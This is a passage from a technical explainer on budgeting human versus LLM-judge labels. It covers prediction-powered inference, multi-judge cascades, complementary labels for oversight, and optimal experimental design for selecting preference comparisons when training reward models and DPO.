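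Stratified selection also helps, but its gains partly overlap with those from correction because both methods use the same information. Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten bins by the judge's score, drew the same proportion of each bin for human labelling, and averaged the human labels without correction. This method produced the gains reported above. Adding the best possible linear correction lowered the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, although correction alone had helped about as much as the bins did.

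Giving some bins more human labels than others can increase the gain further, but it can also increase the error. Liu and colleagues used the judge's scores to estimate which bins were most uncertain and gave those bins more labels. For one question-answering system, this raised the total gain over random sampling from 2.7 to 5.4. For another, it eliminated a gain of 1.5. The worst result came from a bin where the scores were close to 1 but only 77% of the answers were supported. That bin received 5 human labels instead of 25, and the squared error for the whole system rose by 72%.

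Evaluating each subject separately helped little with the strongest models in Dorner and colleagues' tests. When GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the savings factor was below 2 in every one of MMLU's 57 subjects. It exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama did.

### When a tuned proxy does harm

PPI++ intervals can fail to improve on classical ones when the evaluator has to estimate the tuning weight from only a few expert labels, although the PPI++ paper says they "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate the exact loss from estimating the weight, assuming unlimited proxy labels.

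For normally distributed data, the tuned estimate beats the expert labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). Cross-fitting splits the expert labels in half, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. This raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Expert labels | Correlation needed, same labels used throughout | Correlation needed, cross-fitting |
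|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With cross-fitting, a proxy unrelated to the expert's labels does only modest harm. It multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), whatever the distribution, which adds 11% with n = 20 expert labels and 2% with n = 100. A good proxy is also less useful when there are few expert labels. By the formula for normal data, a proxy as good as the one in the running example has an efficiency factor of about 1.8 with 10 expert labels, instead of 2.6. With 180 labels, the loss is negligible.

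Real data can require more true labels than the formula predicts before a proxy helps. Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein data with predictions from AlphaFold, whose correlation with the true labels was 0.81. With normally distributed data, a proxy with that correlation would help from 4 true labels on, or 8 with cross-fitting. On the protein data, it took about 10, or 20 with cross-fitting.

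The confidence intervals are a bigger worry. If the evaluator uses the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the variance, the calculated variance is always lower than that of the expert labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. With 20 labels from the protein data, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals that were about as reliable as the ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues found a related problem when testing whether one system beats another. In small simulated samples, the standard test based on the tuned estimate produced too many false positives. They recommend a permutation test, which compares the result with what random swaps of the two systems' scores would produce. This test detects fewer real differences and requires the score differences to be distributed symmetrically.

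These problems matter mainly below about 50 expert labels. In Mani and colleagues' example with yes-or-no labels, no method was best across the whole plausible range of proxy quality at 20 labels, but the tuned estimate was best throughout that range at 50. An evaluator with fewer labels can take the weight from earlier data on a similar system, which also avoids underestimating the variance. Score bins don't require a weight, but they need to be wide when labels are scarce. With 100 labels on one of Liu and colleagues' preference datasets, using ten bins for each of four task types left 30 of the 40 bins with two labels each, and five bins per type worked better.

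## What if there are several kinds of cheap label?

An evaluator can usually choose between several cheap raters, such as a small model, a large model and a crowd worker. These raters differ in price and make different mistakes, so the best way to spend the budget may be on a mixture, with the small model labelling every output, the large model some, and the expert a few.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the best mixture. Its method, MultiPPI, treats each combination of raters as a separate option with its own price. With an expert and two judges there are seven combinations: each rater alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. The evaluator decides how many items to label with each combination. The estimate is a weighted sum of the averages from these labels, with weights that make the judges' averages cancel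 in expectation, as they do with one proxy.

### Which combinations to buy

Besides the prices, the calculation needs the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of labels varies together. The evaluator estimates it from a sample of items that have every label. Write C_I for the part of the table that covers combination I, and n_I for the number of items that get this combination. The purchases then add up to:

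information = sum over all combinations of n_I × C_I⁻¹

Each C_I⁻¹ has zeros for the labels that the combination leaves out. Inverting the total gives the variance of the estimated expert average, so more information reduces the variance, but with diminishing returns. This makes the problem convex, meaning that the average of two shopping lists never has a higher variance than the average of their two variances. A list that no small change can improve is therefore the best list overall, and standard software finds it quickly. The software may suggest buying a fractional number of labels, such as 86.4, which the evaluator rounds down.

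If the covariances are known, no other estimator with the same budget, even a biased or nonlinear one, has a smaller worst-case error over all distributions with those covariances. But the number of combinations doubles with each new judge. Cowen-Breen and colleagues also tried a shorter list of combinations, with each judge alone, all the judges together, and all the judges plus the expert, and it worked about as well as the full list.

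In this set-up the cheap score is optional, because the evaluator can buy expert labels alone. If there is only one judge and its price simply adds to the expert's, the evaluator buys only expert labels below the break-even correlation and gets a proxy label for every item above it.

### Why larger budgets favour dearer judges

If one budget pays for everything, the best proportions don't depend on its size, as under the single-proxy square-root rule. They change with the budget's size if the evaluator has a fixed set of expert labels and the budget pays only for judges, as in the MultiPPI experiments.

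Suppose the evaluator already has 180 expert labels, and the judges have labelled those items too. Another M labels from a judge whose correlation with the expert is ρ remove this share of the variance that the expert labels alone would give:

ρ² × M/(180 + M)

While M is small, each dollar removes an amount of variance proportional to ρ² divided by the judge's price, which favours cheap judges. Once M is large, the fraction is close to 1 and only ρ² matters, so accurate judges are the better choice.

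Suppose the large judge is the $1 proxy from the running example, with a ρ² of 0.61. The small judge costs 10 cents and has a ρ² of 0.36, and its labels add no information beyond the large judge's. The last column uses a cascade, in which the expert labels correct the large judge and the large judge's labels correct the small one.

| Spent on judges | Variance removed, small judge | Variance removed, large judge | Variance removed, cascade |
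|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 26% | 13% | 26% |
| $200 | 33% | 32% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 35% | 52% | 54% |
| $2,000 | 36% | 56% | 57% |

With $50, the cascade uses only the small judge. With $200, it buys about 110 extra labels from the large judge and 910 from the small one. Mixing the two judges helps most near the budget at which they are equally good, and adds little once the budget is large enough to buy plenty of labels from the large judge.

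### Three tests of MultiPPI

Cowen-Breen and colleagues started each test with 250 fully labelled items and varied the budget for judges from zero to the cost of 2,000 queries to the most expensive judge. They compared MultiPPI with three alternatives: the labelled items alone, PPI++ with one judge, and PPI++ with all the judges together. Across 500,000 trials per setting, MultiPPI had the lowest squared error at every budget in all three tests.

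The first test estimated how often people preferred GPT-4 to Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro without its thinking mode, at relative prices of 0.30 and 1.25. Flash was the best single judge at every budget, because Pro cost about four times as much and correlated no better with the human votes. Pro was useful only when the budget was large and it was combined with Flash.

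In the second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked 500 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems for errors. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words and asked for a verdict each time, which gave them four judges. Getting the 500-word verdict also makes the shorter ones available at little extra cost, so a combination of judges costs less than running each one separately. MultiPPI relied on the 125-word judge at small budgets and moved to a cascade as the budget grew. Longer reasoning raised the verdicts' correlation with the right answer but didn't generally reduce their bias, which the correction removes anyway.

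The third test checked AI-written biographies of 524 computer scientists against known facts. The cheap labels came from small debates between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and each debate counted against the budget as the number of copies times the number of rounds. Adding a copy improved accuracy more than adding a round. The trusted label was the majority of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no human expert took part.

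At the largest budgets in this test, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time. As with a single tuning weight, setting the weights on the same items used for the estimate causes a slight bias, and more judge labels narrow the interval without removing the bias. The problem disappeared with 1,000 fully labelled items. With only 10, MultiPPI still had the lowest error, but its intervals were far too narrow, as were those of the other methods.

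### Choosing judges item by item

MultiPPI determines how many labels of each kind to buy but not which items should get them. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) adds that choice. Its method, AM-PPI, uses easily computed features of an item, such as the length of a medical note, to predict how large the error would be after using each possible set of judges. It then picks the judges and sends the item to the expert with a probability based on the expected remaining error, following the square-root rule for selection.

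A better judge is worth its price if it saves enough expert work. In the running example with an easy and a hard half, the best policy sends 12.8% of hard outputs and 4.3% of easy ones to the expert. Suppose a second judge would halve the expected squared error on any output. By the AM-PPI formula, this reduction is worth about $6.70 on a hard output and $2.40 on an easy one, counting both the expert checks it avoids and the variance it removes. If the second judge costs $4 per output, it is worth using only on hard outputs.

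An output that is certain to go to the expert doesn't need a judge, because the correction replaces the judge's label. AM-PPI includes only routes with at least one judge, so it can't avoid the cost of that label.

Brawand and colleagues tested AM-PPI on 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, always with one cheap and one expensive predictor. Its confidence intervals were on average 20% narrower than those from spending the same budget on randomly chosen expert labels, which is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many expert labels. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time.

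Much of this gain doesn't require several judges. A version of AM-PPI restricted to the expensive predictor made the intervals 15% narrower. On a bank marketing dataset, AM-PPI used only the cheap predictor for at least 90% of the items and beat the better single-predictor version by 1.7%. On a census dataset, where it used both predictors more evenly, the advantage was 7.5%.

The comparison also leaves out the expert labels needed to train the error predictions. In a one-time evaluation, the cost of those labels could cancel the saving. AM-PPI makes more sense for repeated monitoring, as long as the kinds of errors don't change much.

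### Full labels or preferences?

Sometimes a cheap label comes from asking a person an easier question. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers two AI models that have each guessed a score for every item. A rater can give the true score (a full label) or, for less money, say which guess is closer (a preference). The full label also shows which guess is closer.

Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), buys some preferences if:

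price of a full label/price of a preference > (1 − R₀²)/(R₁² − R₀²)

When the goal is to estimate an average, R₀² is the share of the variance in true scores that the AI guesses and other known features explain. R₁² is the share explained when the preference is also known. If the guesses explain 50% and preferences raise this to 60%, preferences are worth buying when a full label costs more than five times as much as a preference.

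As with cheap proxies, the gain just above the threshold is small. If a full label costs 20 times as much as a preference, the best mixture in this example lowers the variance from having few labels by only about 6%. Even if preferences were free, they could lower it by no more than 20%.

Preferences can't fully replace full labels. If the models guess 12 and 15, a rater would prefer 15 whether the true score is 16 or 25, so collecting more such answers wouldn't show how far off the better guess is. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero, unless preferences contain all the information that full labels do.

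The researchers tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". Full labels cost 20 to 200 times as much as preferences. PCAL gave shorter confidence intervals than spending everything on full labels, with or without the AI guesses, and choosing the items individually shortened them further. But the researchers calculated the preferences from the known ratings, so every preference was correct. Real raters would make mistakes, especially when the two guesses are similar, which would make preferences less useful.

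### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have a heart condition without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each specialist covers one of the K answers. For every question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer they cover is correct. A "yes" gives a full label, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one answer.

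When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers. A complementary label rules out one of those at random, so it exposes the mistake with probability 1/(K − 1). The AI's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of complementary labels that rule out the AI's answer

With four possible answers, if 5% of the complementary labels rule out the AI's choice, its accuracy is about 85%.

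This estimate is unbiased but noisy because most mistakes go unnoticed. Matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. With four answers and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 labels. With 16 answers and 20% accuracy, it is 71.

The evaluator can combine both kinds of label by weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. In the four-answer case, a hundred questions to specialists would produce about 25 full labels and 75 complementary ones, which together are as informative as 47 full labels. With 16 answers and 20% accuracy, a hundred questions are only as informative as about 8 full labels, and most of that information comes from the six or so specialists who say "yes".

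Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, simulating the complementary labels from the answer key. On medical abstracts sorted by disease, adding complementary labels to the full labels cut the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 percentage points. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the standard error fell only from 2.89 to 2.59 points.

The specialists must be chosen at random. A hospital would send a patient with chest pain to the cardiologist, but an AI is also most likely to wrongly suggest a heart condition for such a patient. The complementary labels would then reveal a disproportionate share of the AI's mistakes, and the accuracy estimate would be too low.

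### Should weak judges be dropped?

A judge is useless only if its verdicts add nothing to those of the other judges. Evaluators with many judges often keep the most accurate and discard the rest, which can lose useful information. For example, a judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts.

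Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with selected judges on four benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Li weighted each judge by its record on items with known answers, combined the votes into probabilities, and then calibrated these to match how often they were right.

Before calibration, keeping only the best judges helped. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the three best judges picked the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the whole panel. After calibration, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the best judges alone. Li measured this by log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. Keeping only the five best judges raised the loss by 19% to 31% on three benchmarks and by 123% on the fourth. In one comparison, the ten best judges did about as well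 as the full panel of 53, which included two judges that were right less than half the time.

The size of the advantage is doubtful, however. The full panel's calibrated loss on JudgeBench was 0.016. Each wrong choice adds at least 0.69 to the total before averaging, so the panel must have been right on over 97% of the pairs, compared with 74% for the same votes before calibration. Rescaling the probabilities wouldn't normally raise accuracy that much, but it could if the data listed the correct answer first in nearly every pair, because calibration would then favour the first answer regardless of the judges' votes. The paper's main text doesn't explain the increase.

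The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges is stronger, but it assumes that the evaluator knows how reliable they are. When estimating an average, the evaluator has to estimate every judge's weight from the same few expert labels. For normally distributed data and unlimited proxy labels, estimating weights for k judges from n expert labels multiplies the variance of the estimated average by (n − 2)/(n − k − 2). Suppose nine extra judges raise the explained share of the variance in expert labels from 61% to 65%. Adding them lowers the variance of the estimated average by about 5% with 180 expert labels, but raises it by about 11% with 50.

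Evaluators can reduce this problem by estimating fewer quantities. Li's method estimates each judge's accuracy separately instead of fitting all the weights together. Cowen-Breen and colleagues shrink the estimated covariances toward a simpler pattern, which worked better in their tests than the raw estimates.

### Estimating an average or deciding each case

Good probabilities for individual items matter most when someone has to act on every item, for example by blocking flawed outputs. In an escalation scheme, a cheap judge decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a better judge or an expert. According to Li, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses calibrated confidence to decide when to pass a case on.

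When the goal is to decide individual cases rather than estimate an average, an output should go to the expert if the expected loss from trusting the proxy exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose an expert check costs $100 and a wrong decision costs $1,000. In the running example, the proxy is wrong on 18% of hard outputs, for an expected loss of $180 each, so all of them should go to the expert. The expected loss on easy outputs is only $20 each, because the proxy is wrong on 2% of them, so they should all keep their proxy labels.

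This policy gets 99% of the decisions right, but its verdicts give a biased failure rate. The errors left in the easy half are mostly false alarms, so the rate comes out at 30.6% instead of 30%. Sampling error would hide that difference in a few hundred outputs, but with 10,000 the standard error is only 0.46 points, which is smaller than the 0.6-point bias. The evaluator can't measure the bias without checking some easy outputs.

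The bias goes away if the expert also labels a random 10% of the easy outputs and the estimate uses the usual inverse-probability weights. This raises the average expert cost from $50 to $55 per output. For 10,000 outputs, it lowers the typical error from 0.76 to 0.55 points.

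## Which comparisons should people judge when fitting a reward model?

An evaluator who wants a failure rate estimates one number, and every output counts equally toward it. A reward model, which scores the answers of an AI system being trained to earn high scores, contains many unknown numbers. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length and its number of factual errors, and the developer learns the weights from people's judgments. If two answers are equally long, a person's choice between them can't show how much length matters. The developer therefore learns far more from some judgments than from others, even when the proxy is equally reliable on all of them.

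### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from pairs, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each a mark. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, links these choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points to 90%.

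If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the difference in reward between answers A and B is x·θ, where x lists the differences in their features and θ lists the weights. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. Suppose people value an extra hundred words at 0.5 points and an extra error at −1 point. If A is 200 words longer than B and has one more error, the difference is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so people split evenly between A and B.

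### How much does one comparison teach?

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. The variance of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the information, so doubling the information halves the variance. For a yes-or-no verdict, the information is the squared slope of the probability, meaning how fast it changes with the unknown quantity, divided by the variance of the verdict. In the Bradley–Terry model the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), which leaves:

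information about the reward difference = p(1 − p)

The information in a comparison with even odds is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 90:10 odds it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so you need almost three of these comparisons to learn as much. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which you learn little about either player.

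The two answers' features also have to differ for a comparison to be informative. If length is the only feature that can differ, the information about its weight is p(1 − p)x², so two answers of the same length give even odds but no information. With the weight of 0.5 above, a difference of 100 words gives 0.24 and a difference of 1,000 words gives 0.66. The best difference is about 480 words, which gives 1.76, although people would then choose the longer answer 92% of the time. With several features, a pair can have both even odds and large differences if some differences favor one answer and some favor the other, as with the longer answer with the extra error.

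### D-optimal and A-optimal designs

With many weights, the information becomes a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each weight. Each comparison adds its own contribution:

M = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

The product x xᵀ is the table of all the feature differences multiplied by one another. The inverse, M⁻¹, approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted weights. To say that one set of comparisons is better than another, a designer has to reduce this table to a single number, and there are two common ways to do it:

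D-optimal: choose comparisons that maximise det(M)

A-optimal: choose comparisons that minimise tr(M⁻¹)

The determinant, det, is larger when the region of plausible weights has a smaller volume, so a D-optimal design makes that volume as small as possible. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the table, so an A-optimal design minimises the sum of the weights' variances.

Suppose a developer can buy 100 comparisons, n₁ between answers that differ only in tone and n₂ between answers that differ only in accuracy. People split evenly on tone and choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. Each feature difference is one unit. Spending everything on tone gives a determinant of zero, because the weight on accuracy stays unknown. The D-optimal design maximises 0.25n₁ × 0.09n₂, which gives 50 comparisons of each kind. The A-optimal design minimises 1/(0.25n₁) + 1/(0.09n₂), which gives about 38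 on tone and 62 on accuracy, because the accuracy weight is harder to learn. The D-optimal design has the advantage that it stays the same if length is measured in words instead of hundreds of words, while the A-optimal design changes.

A developer can also build a D-optimal set one pair at a time. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course give the gain from adding a pair:

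gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) × xᵀΣx)

Σ is the current covariance matrix, so xᵀΣx measures the model's remaining uncertainty about this pair's reward difference. The formula multiplies this by p(1 − p), which is large when people are likely to disagree about the pair. If the model already estimates that disagreement precisely, xᵀΣx is small and another label adds little information. Pairs that resemble earlier ones also have a small xᵀΣx, so choosing pairs with this formula spreads the comparisons over different kinds of answers.

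### What is a cheap verdict worth?

Suppose a proxy gives the expert's verdict but flips 20% of them at random. If the expert prefers A with probability p, the proxy prefers A with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so its slope is only 0.6 times as steep as the expert's. For an even comparison, the proxy's verdict carries (0.6 × 0.25)²/0.25 = 0.09 units of information, or 36% of what an expert's verdict carries. If the proxy costs a hundredth as much, it yields 36 times as much information per dollar. For a 90:10 comparison, the proxy keeps only 17% of the expert's information, because random flips hide the rare dissenting verdicts. Cheap raters of this kind are therefore most useful on close pairs.

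A proxy that flips a share ε of verdicts keeps (1 − 2ε)² of the information in an even comparison. A proxy that flips 45% of verdicts keeps 1%, so it gives as much information per dollar as the expert if each label costs a hundredth as much. Raters can also differ in reliability, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a D-optimal design to choose the conversation and its rater together.

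These figures look far better than the savings in measurement. On even comparisons, this proxy's verdicts have a correlation of 0.6 with the expert's. A proxy with that correlation, even a free one, could multiply the value of expert labels by at most 1.6 when the goal was an unbiased average. The factor of 36 is possible only because the calculation assumes that the proxy's errors are random and occur at a known rate. Under that assumption, enough proxy verdicts can replace any number of expert ones.

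Real judges make systematic errors. Suppose a model judge agrees with people about factual errors but values an extra hundred words at 1 point, while people value them at 0.5. A developer spends $10,000 on 10,000 of its verdicts, all on pairs that differ by a hundred words. The fitted weight on length is then about 1, with a standard error of 0.02. The same money would buy 100 expert verdicts, which would give a less precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.21, but one centered on the correct value of 0.5. People would accept one extra error in exchange for 200 more words, but a system trained on the model judge's verdicts would accept it for 100. Neither design criterion detects this bias, because both measure only variance.

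Choosing comparisons carefully can even make the bias worse. Imagine a judge that overrates long answers about code and underrates long answers about medicine, so that the two errors cancel in a mixed test set. If the design buys mostly code comparisons, they no longer cancel. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a general formula for this shift and propose a design that allows for it. Their model gives the judge its own extra weights a on a set of features w:

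P(judge prefers A) = σ(x·θ + w·a)

The design then counts only the information about people's weights θ that remains after the judge's weights have also been estimated:

effective information = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

A is the information that the human and judge labels would carry about θ if the judge's extra weights were known, D is the information about those extra weights, and C measures how far the two overlap. If the judge's weight on length may differ from people's, the overlap on length is complete, and only human verdicts help to estimate how much people value length, however many judge verdicts are collected. Judge verdicts can still help to estimate the weight people put on factual errors, as long as the model assumes that the judge gives them the same weight.

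### Choosing the questions in advance

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) turns the D-optimal criterion into a practical algorithm called Dope. The algorithm starts with a set of prompts, each with K candidate answers, and a budget of n questions. In each question, a person ranks all K answers to one prompt.

1. Represent every answer by a list of features, and calculate the feature differences for every pair of answers to the same prompt.
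2. Find the probability of asking about each prompt that maximises the determinant of the expected information. This is a convex problem, so standard software finds the best solution.
3. Draw n prompts with those probabilities and ask people to rank the answers.
4. Fit the weights to the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers.
5. Score every answer with the fitted weights and sort the answers to each prompt.

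The second step can't use p(1 − p), because p is unknown until the weights are fitted. Dope leaves that factor out and uses only feature differences. Its choice of questions therefore doesn't depend on any answers, so the developer can send them all to annotators at once. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a version that adapts to the answers and saw no benefit when each prompt had two candidates.

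They extend a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to show that the same probabilities also minimise the largest variance in predicted reward across prompts. With d features, the worst squared error is roughly proportional to d²/n, however many prompts there are. Choosing prompts uniformly at random doesn't guarantee this, because it can miss the informative ones. If only one of 2,000 prompts provides information about a feature's weight, 500 random draws have a 22% chance of including it.

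On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the best rival method's result with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each, it needed 300 comparisons, while random choice and two other methods needed 1,000. These conditions were favourable because the researchers reduced each answer to a small set of features, fitted a linear reward to the real preferences, and simulated people who followed that reward exactly. They left fitting an actual language-model reward for later work.

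A D-optimal design can also waste labels if the developer only needs to know which answer is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that the model may be very uncertain how much better A is than B and still be sure that A is better. Another comparison of that kind would narrow the estimate without changing any decision. They propose asking about the pair with the largest value of:

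uncertainty about the reward difference − size of the estimated difference

In their example, each of d pairs tests a different feature. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small value, ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while their method needs d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constant factors.

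Whether those near-ties are worth judging depends on what the reward model is for. Zhao and Jun want the model to rank every pair correctly. But if it will be used to train another system, confusing two almost equally good answers does little harm. Du and colleagues therefore weight each reward error by how much it would change the behaviour of a system tuned to that reward, a weighted form of A-optimality.

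### Tests on deep reward models

Modern reward models are neural networks whose last step is usually a weighted sum of numbers that the earlier layers calculate from the text. Shen and colleagues treated those numbers as the features when choosing a batch of comparisons, retrained the whole network on the resulting judgments, and repeated both steps.

One paper compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, using answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round, a method picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal selection, with or without counting the information already collected, ranked new answers better than those trained with the alternatives, and their results varied less between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best. The paper shows these gains as learning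 curves and doesn't state how many labels they save. Existing reward models supplied the labels, which are probably more consistent than people's.

Du and colleagues tested similar designs with real human votes from Chatbot Arena. They had archived verdicts from 17 model judges and bought 256 to 1,024 of them, along with 32 to 512 human votes. Every method fitted the same model of people and judges, so only the choice of comparisons differed. The researchers measured regret, which is how far a system tuned to the fitted reward would depart from one tuned to a reference reward based on separate human votes:

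| Choice of comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Closest to even odds | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Du and colleagues' criterion, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' criterion, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection halved regret compared with random selection, and allowing for the judges' biases reduced it further. Selecting the pairs closest to even odds did much worse than random selection, probably because many such pairs have similar features. But as the last column shows, the best design predicted people's choices only 0.05 percentage points more accurately than random selection, so the gain in regret depends heavily on the reference reward being the right standard.

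The bias-aware design also requires a description of the kinds of bias to expect. Du and colleagues based theirs on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge verdicts. They didn't count these in the budget, although the total is almost 17 times the largest number of human votes they bought. In a simulation with less historical data, errors in the description made their design worse than the one that ignored bias. A developer without such data would do better to use the plain D-optimal rule or spend the money on human votes.

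Optimal design may be most useful when one person can answer only a few questions. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) used it to generate sets of four images that would reveal a user's taste. GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user's choices for ten styles, such as noir and watercolour. The fitted model correctly predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and did almost as well after 60 choices as after 300. With randomly generated images, accuracy dropped with fewer choices.

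### Selection without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It treats an answer's reward as proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving that answer and the original model's. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, so the same designs do too. In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) approximate the DPO objective as linear in the model's last layer and choose comparisons by the D-optimal rule. They need the approximation because a language model has billions of parameters, which makes the full information matrix impossible to calculate.

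Reported savings vary widely. According to the Stanford slides, well-chosen comparisons can cut annotation costs by 80%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a method that outperformed ordinary DPO while using half as many human labels, although that result doesn't show how well a random half would have done.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of the comparisons to be judged and found no consistent gain from active selection. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. The models kept generating new answers during training, and automatic judges, from small reward models to GPT-5, compared them. Active selection rarely produced a higher win rate than random selection, and each round of selection and training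 took about 20 times as long. It did help when Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness, where some runs with random selection badly damaged the model's general abilities. With one judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection but didn't fall under active selection.

Their result is weaker evidence against D-optimal selection than it may seem, because they tested a different method. It first picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Verdicts on such lopsided pairs carry little information, and Shen and colleagues had already found that choosing by the largest difference did worse than D-optimal selection. Oh and colleagues offer another explanation, which would apply to any selection method: a model's own fresh answers may already be so informative that a random sample is good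 enough. Finding out which explanation is right would require running D-optimal selection in the same setting. Until then, a developer who uses DPO should choose pairs at random by default and switch to a more complicated method only if it does better.

### When some comparisons cost more than others

Comparisons can differ in price, for example because some answers need a specialist or take longer to read. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive an A-optimal rule for this case. Their goal is to rank AI models for a leaderboard, not to fit a reward model. Each prompt and pair of models has its own chance of going to a human:

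chance of a label = √(influence² × p(1 − p)/(λ × price))

Influence is how strongly the pair's odds affect the final ranking scores, and λ is a number that makes the total cost fit the budget. The rule keeps every chance between a chosen minimum and 1. A comparison that costs four times as much gets half the chance, as in Neyman allocation with unequal costs.

The formula also shows that the best comparisons depend on the score the leaderboard reports. If the score is a model's average win rate, every pair has the same influence, so an even comparison should be 5/3 as likely to be chosen as a 90:10 one at the same price. For a Bradley–Terry score, the 90:10 comparison should instead be 5/3 as likely to be chosen as the even one. Near 90%, a small error in the estimated win probability changes a Bradley–Terry score much more than at 50%, so more labels are needed to keep the score precise.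 This is why the A-optimal design above assigned more comparisons to accuracy than to tone.

Frauen and colleagues compared their rule with random labelling over 50 runs on simulated data, using the same budget for both. Their rule's squared error was 8% lower for average win rates, 4% lower for Bradley–Terry scores and 15% lower for a third kind of score, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every case. The main text gives no prices for the simulated comparisons, so the test offers little evidence about how much a developer would save by taking unequal prices into account.

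## How should the budget be split when the labels train a model?

The square-root rule for measuring a failure rate gives the same proportions of proxy and expert labels for every budget, but the best proportions for training a model can change completely with the size of the budget. In experiments by Mallen and Belrose, the best plan was to buy only cheap labels on a small budget, only accurate labels on a large one, and both in between.

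### Why training can tolerate wrong labels

Suppose a judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. More verdicts won't remove the bias in its estimate of the failure rate, but a model trained on them could still learn to recognise flaws perfectly, though more slowly than from correct verdicts. The judge flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, so a model that predicts the more common verdict for each kind of output is always right.

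Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. If the judge passes every program with a certain weakness, the model will probably learn to pass them too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth, no matter how many labels it gets.

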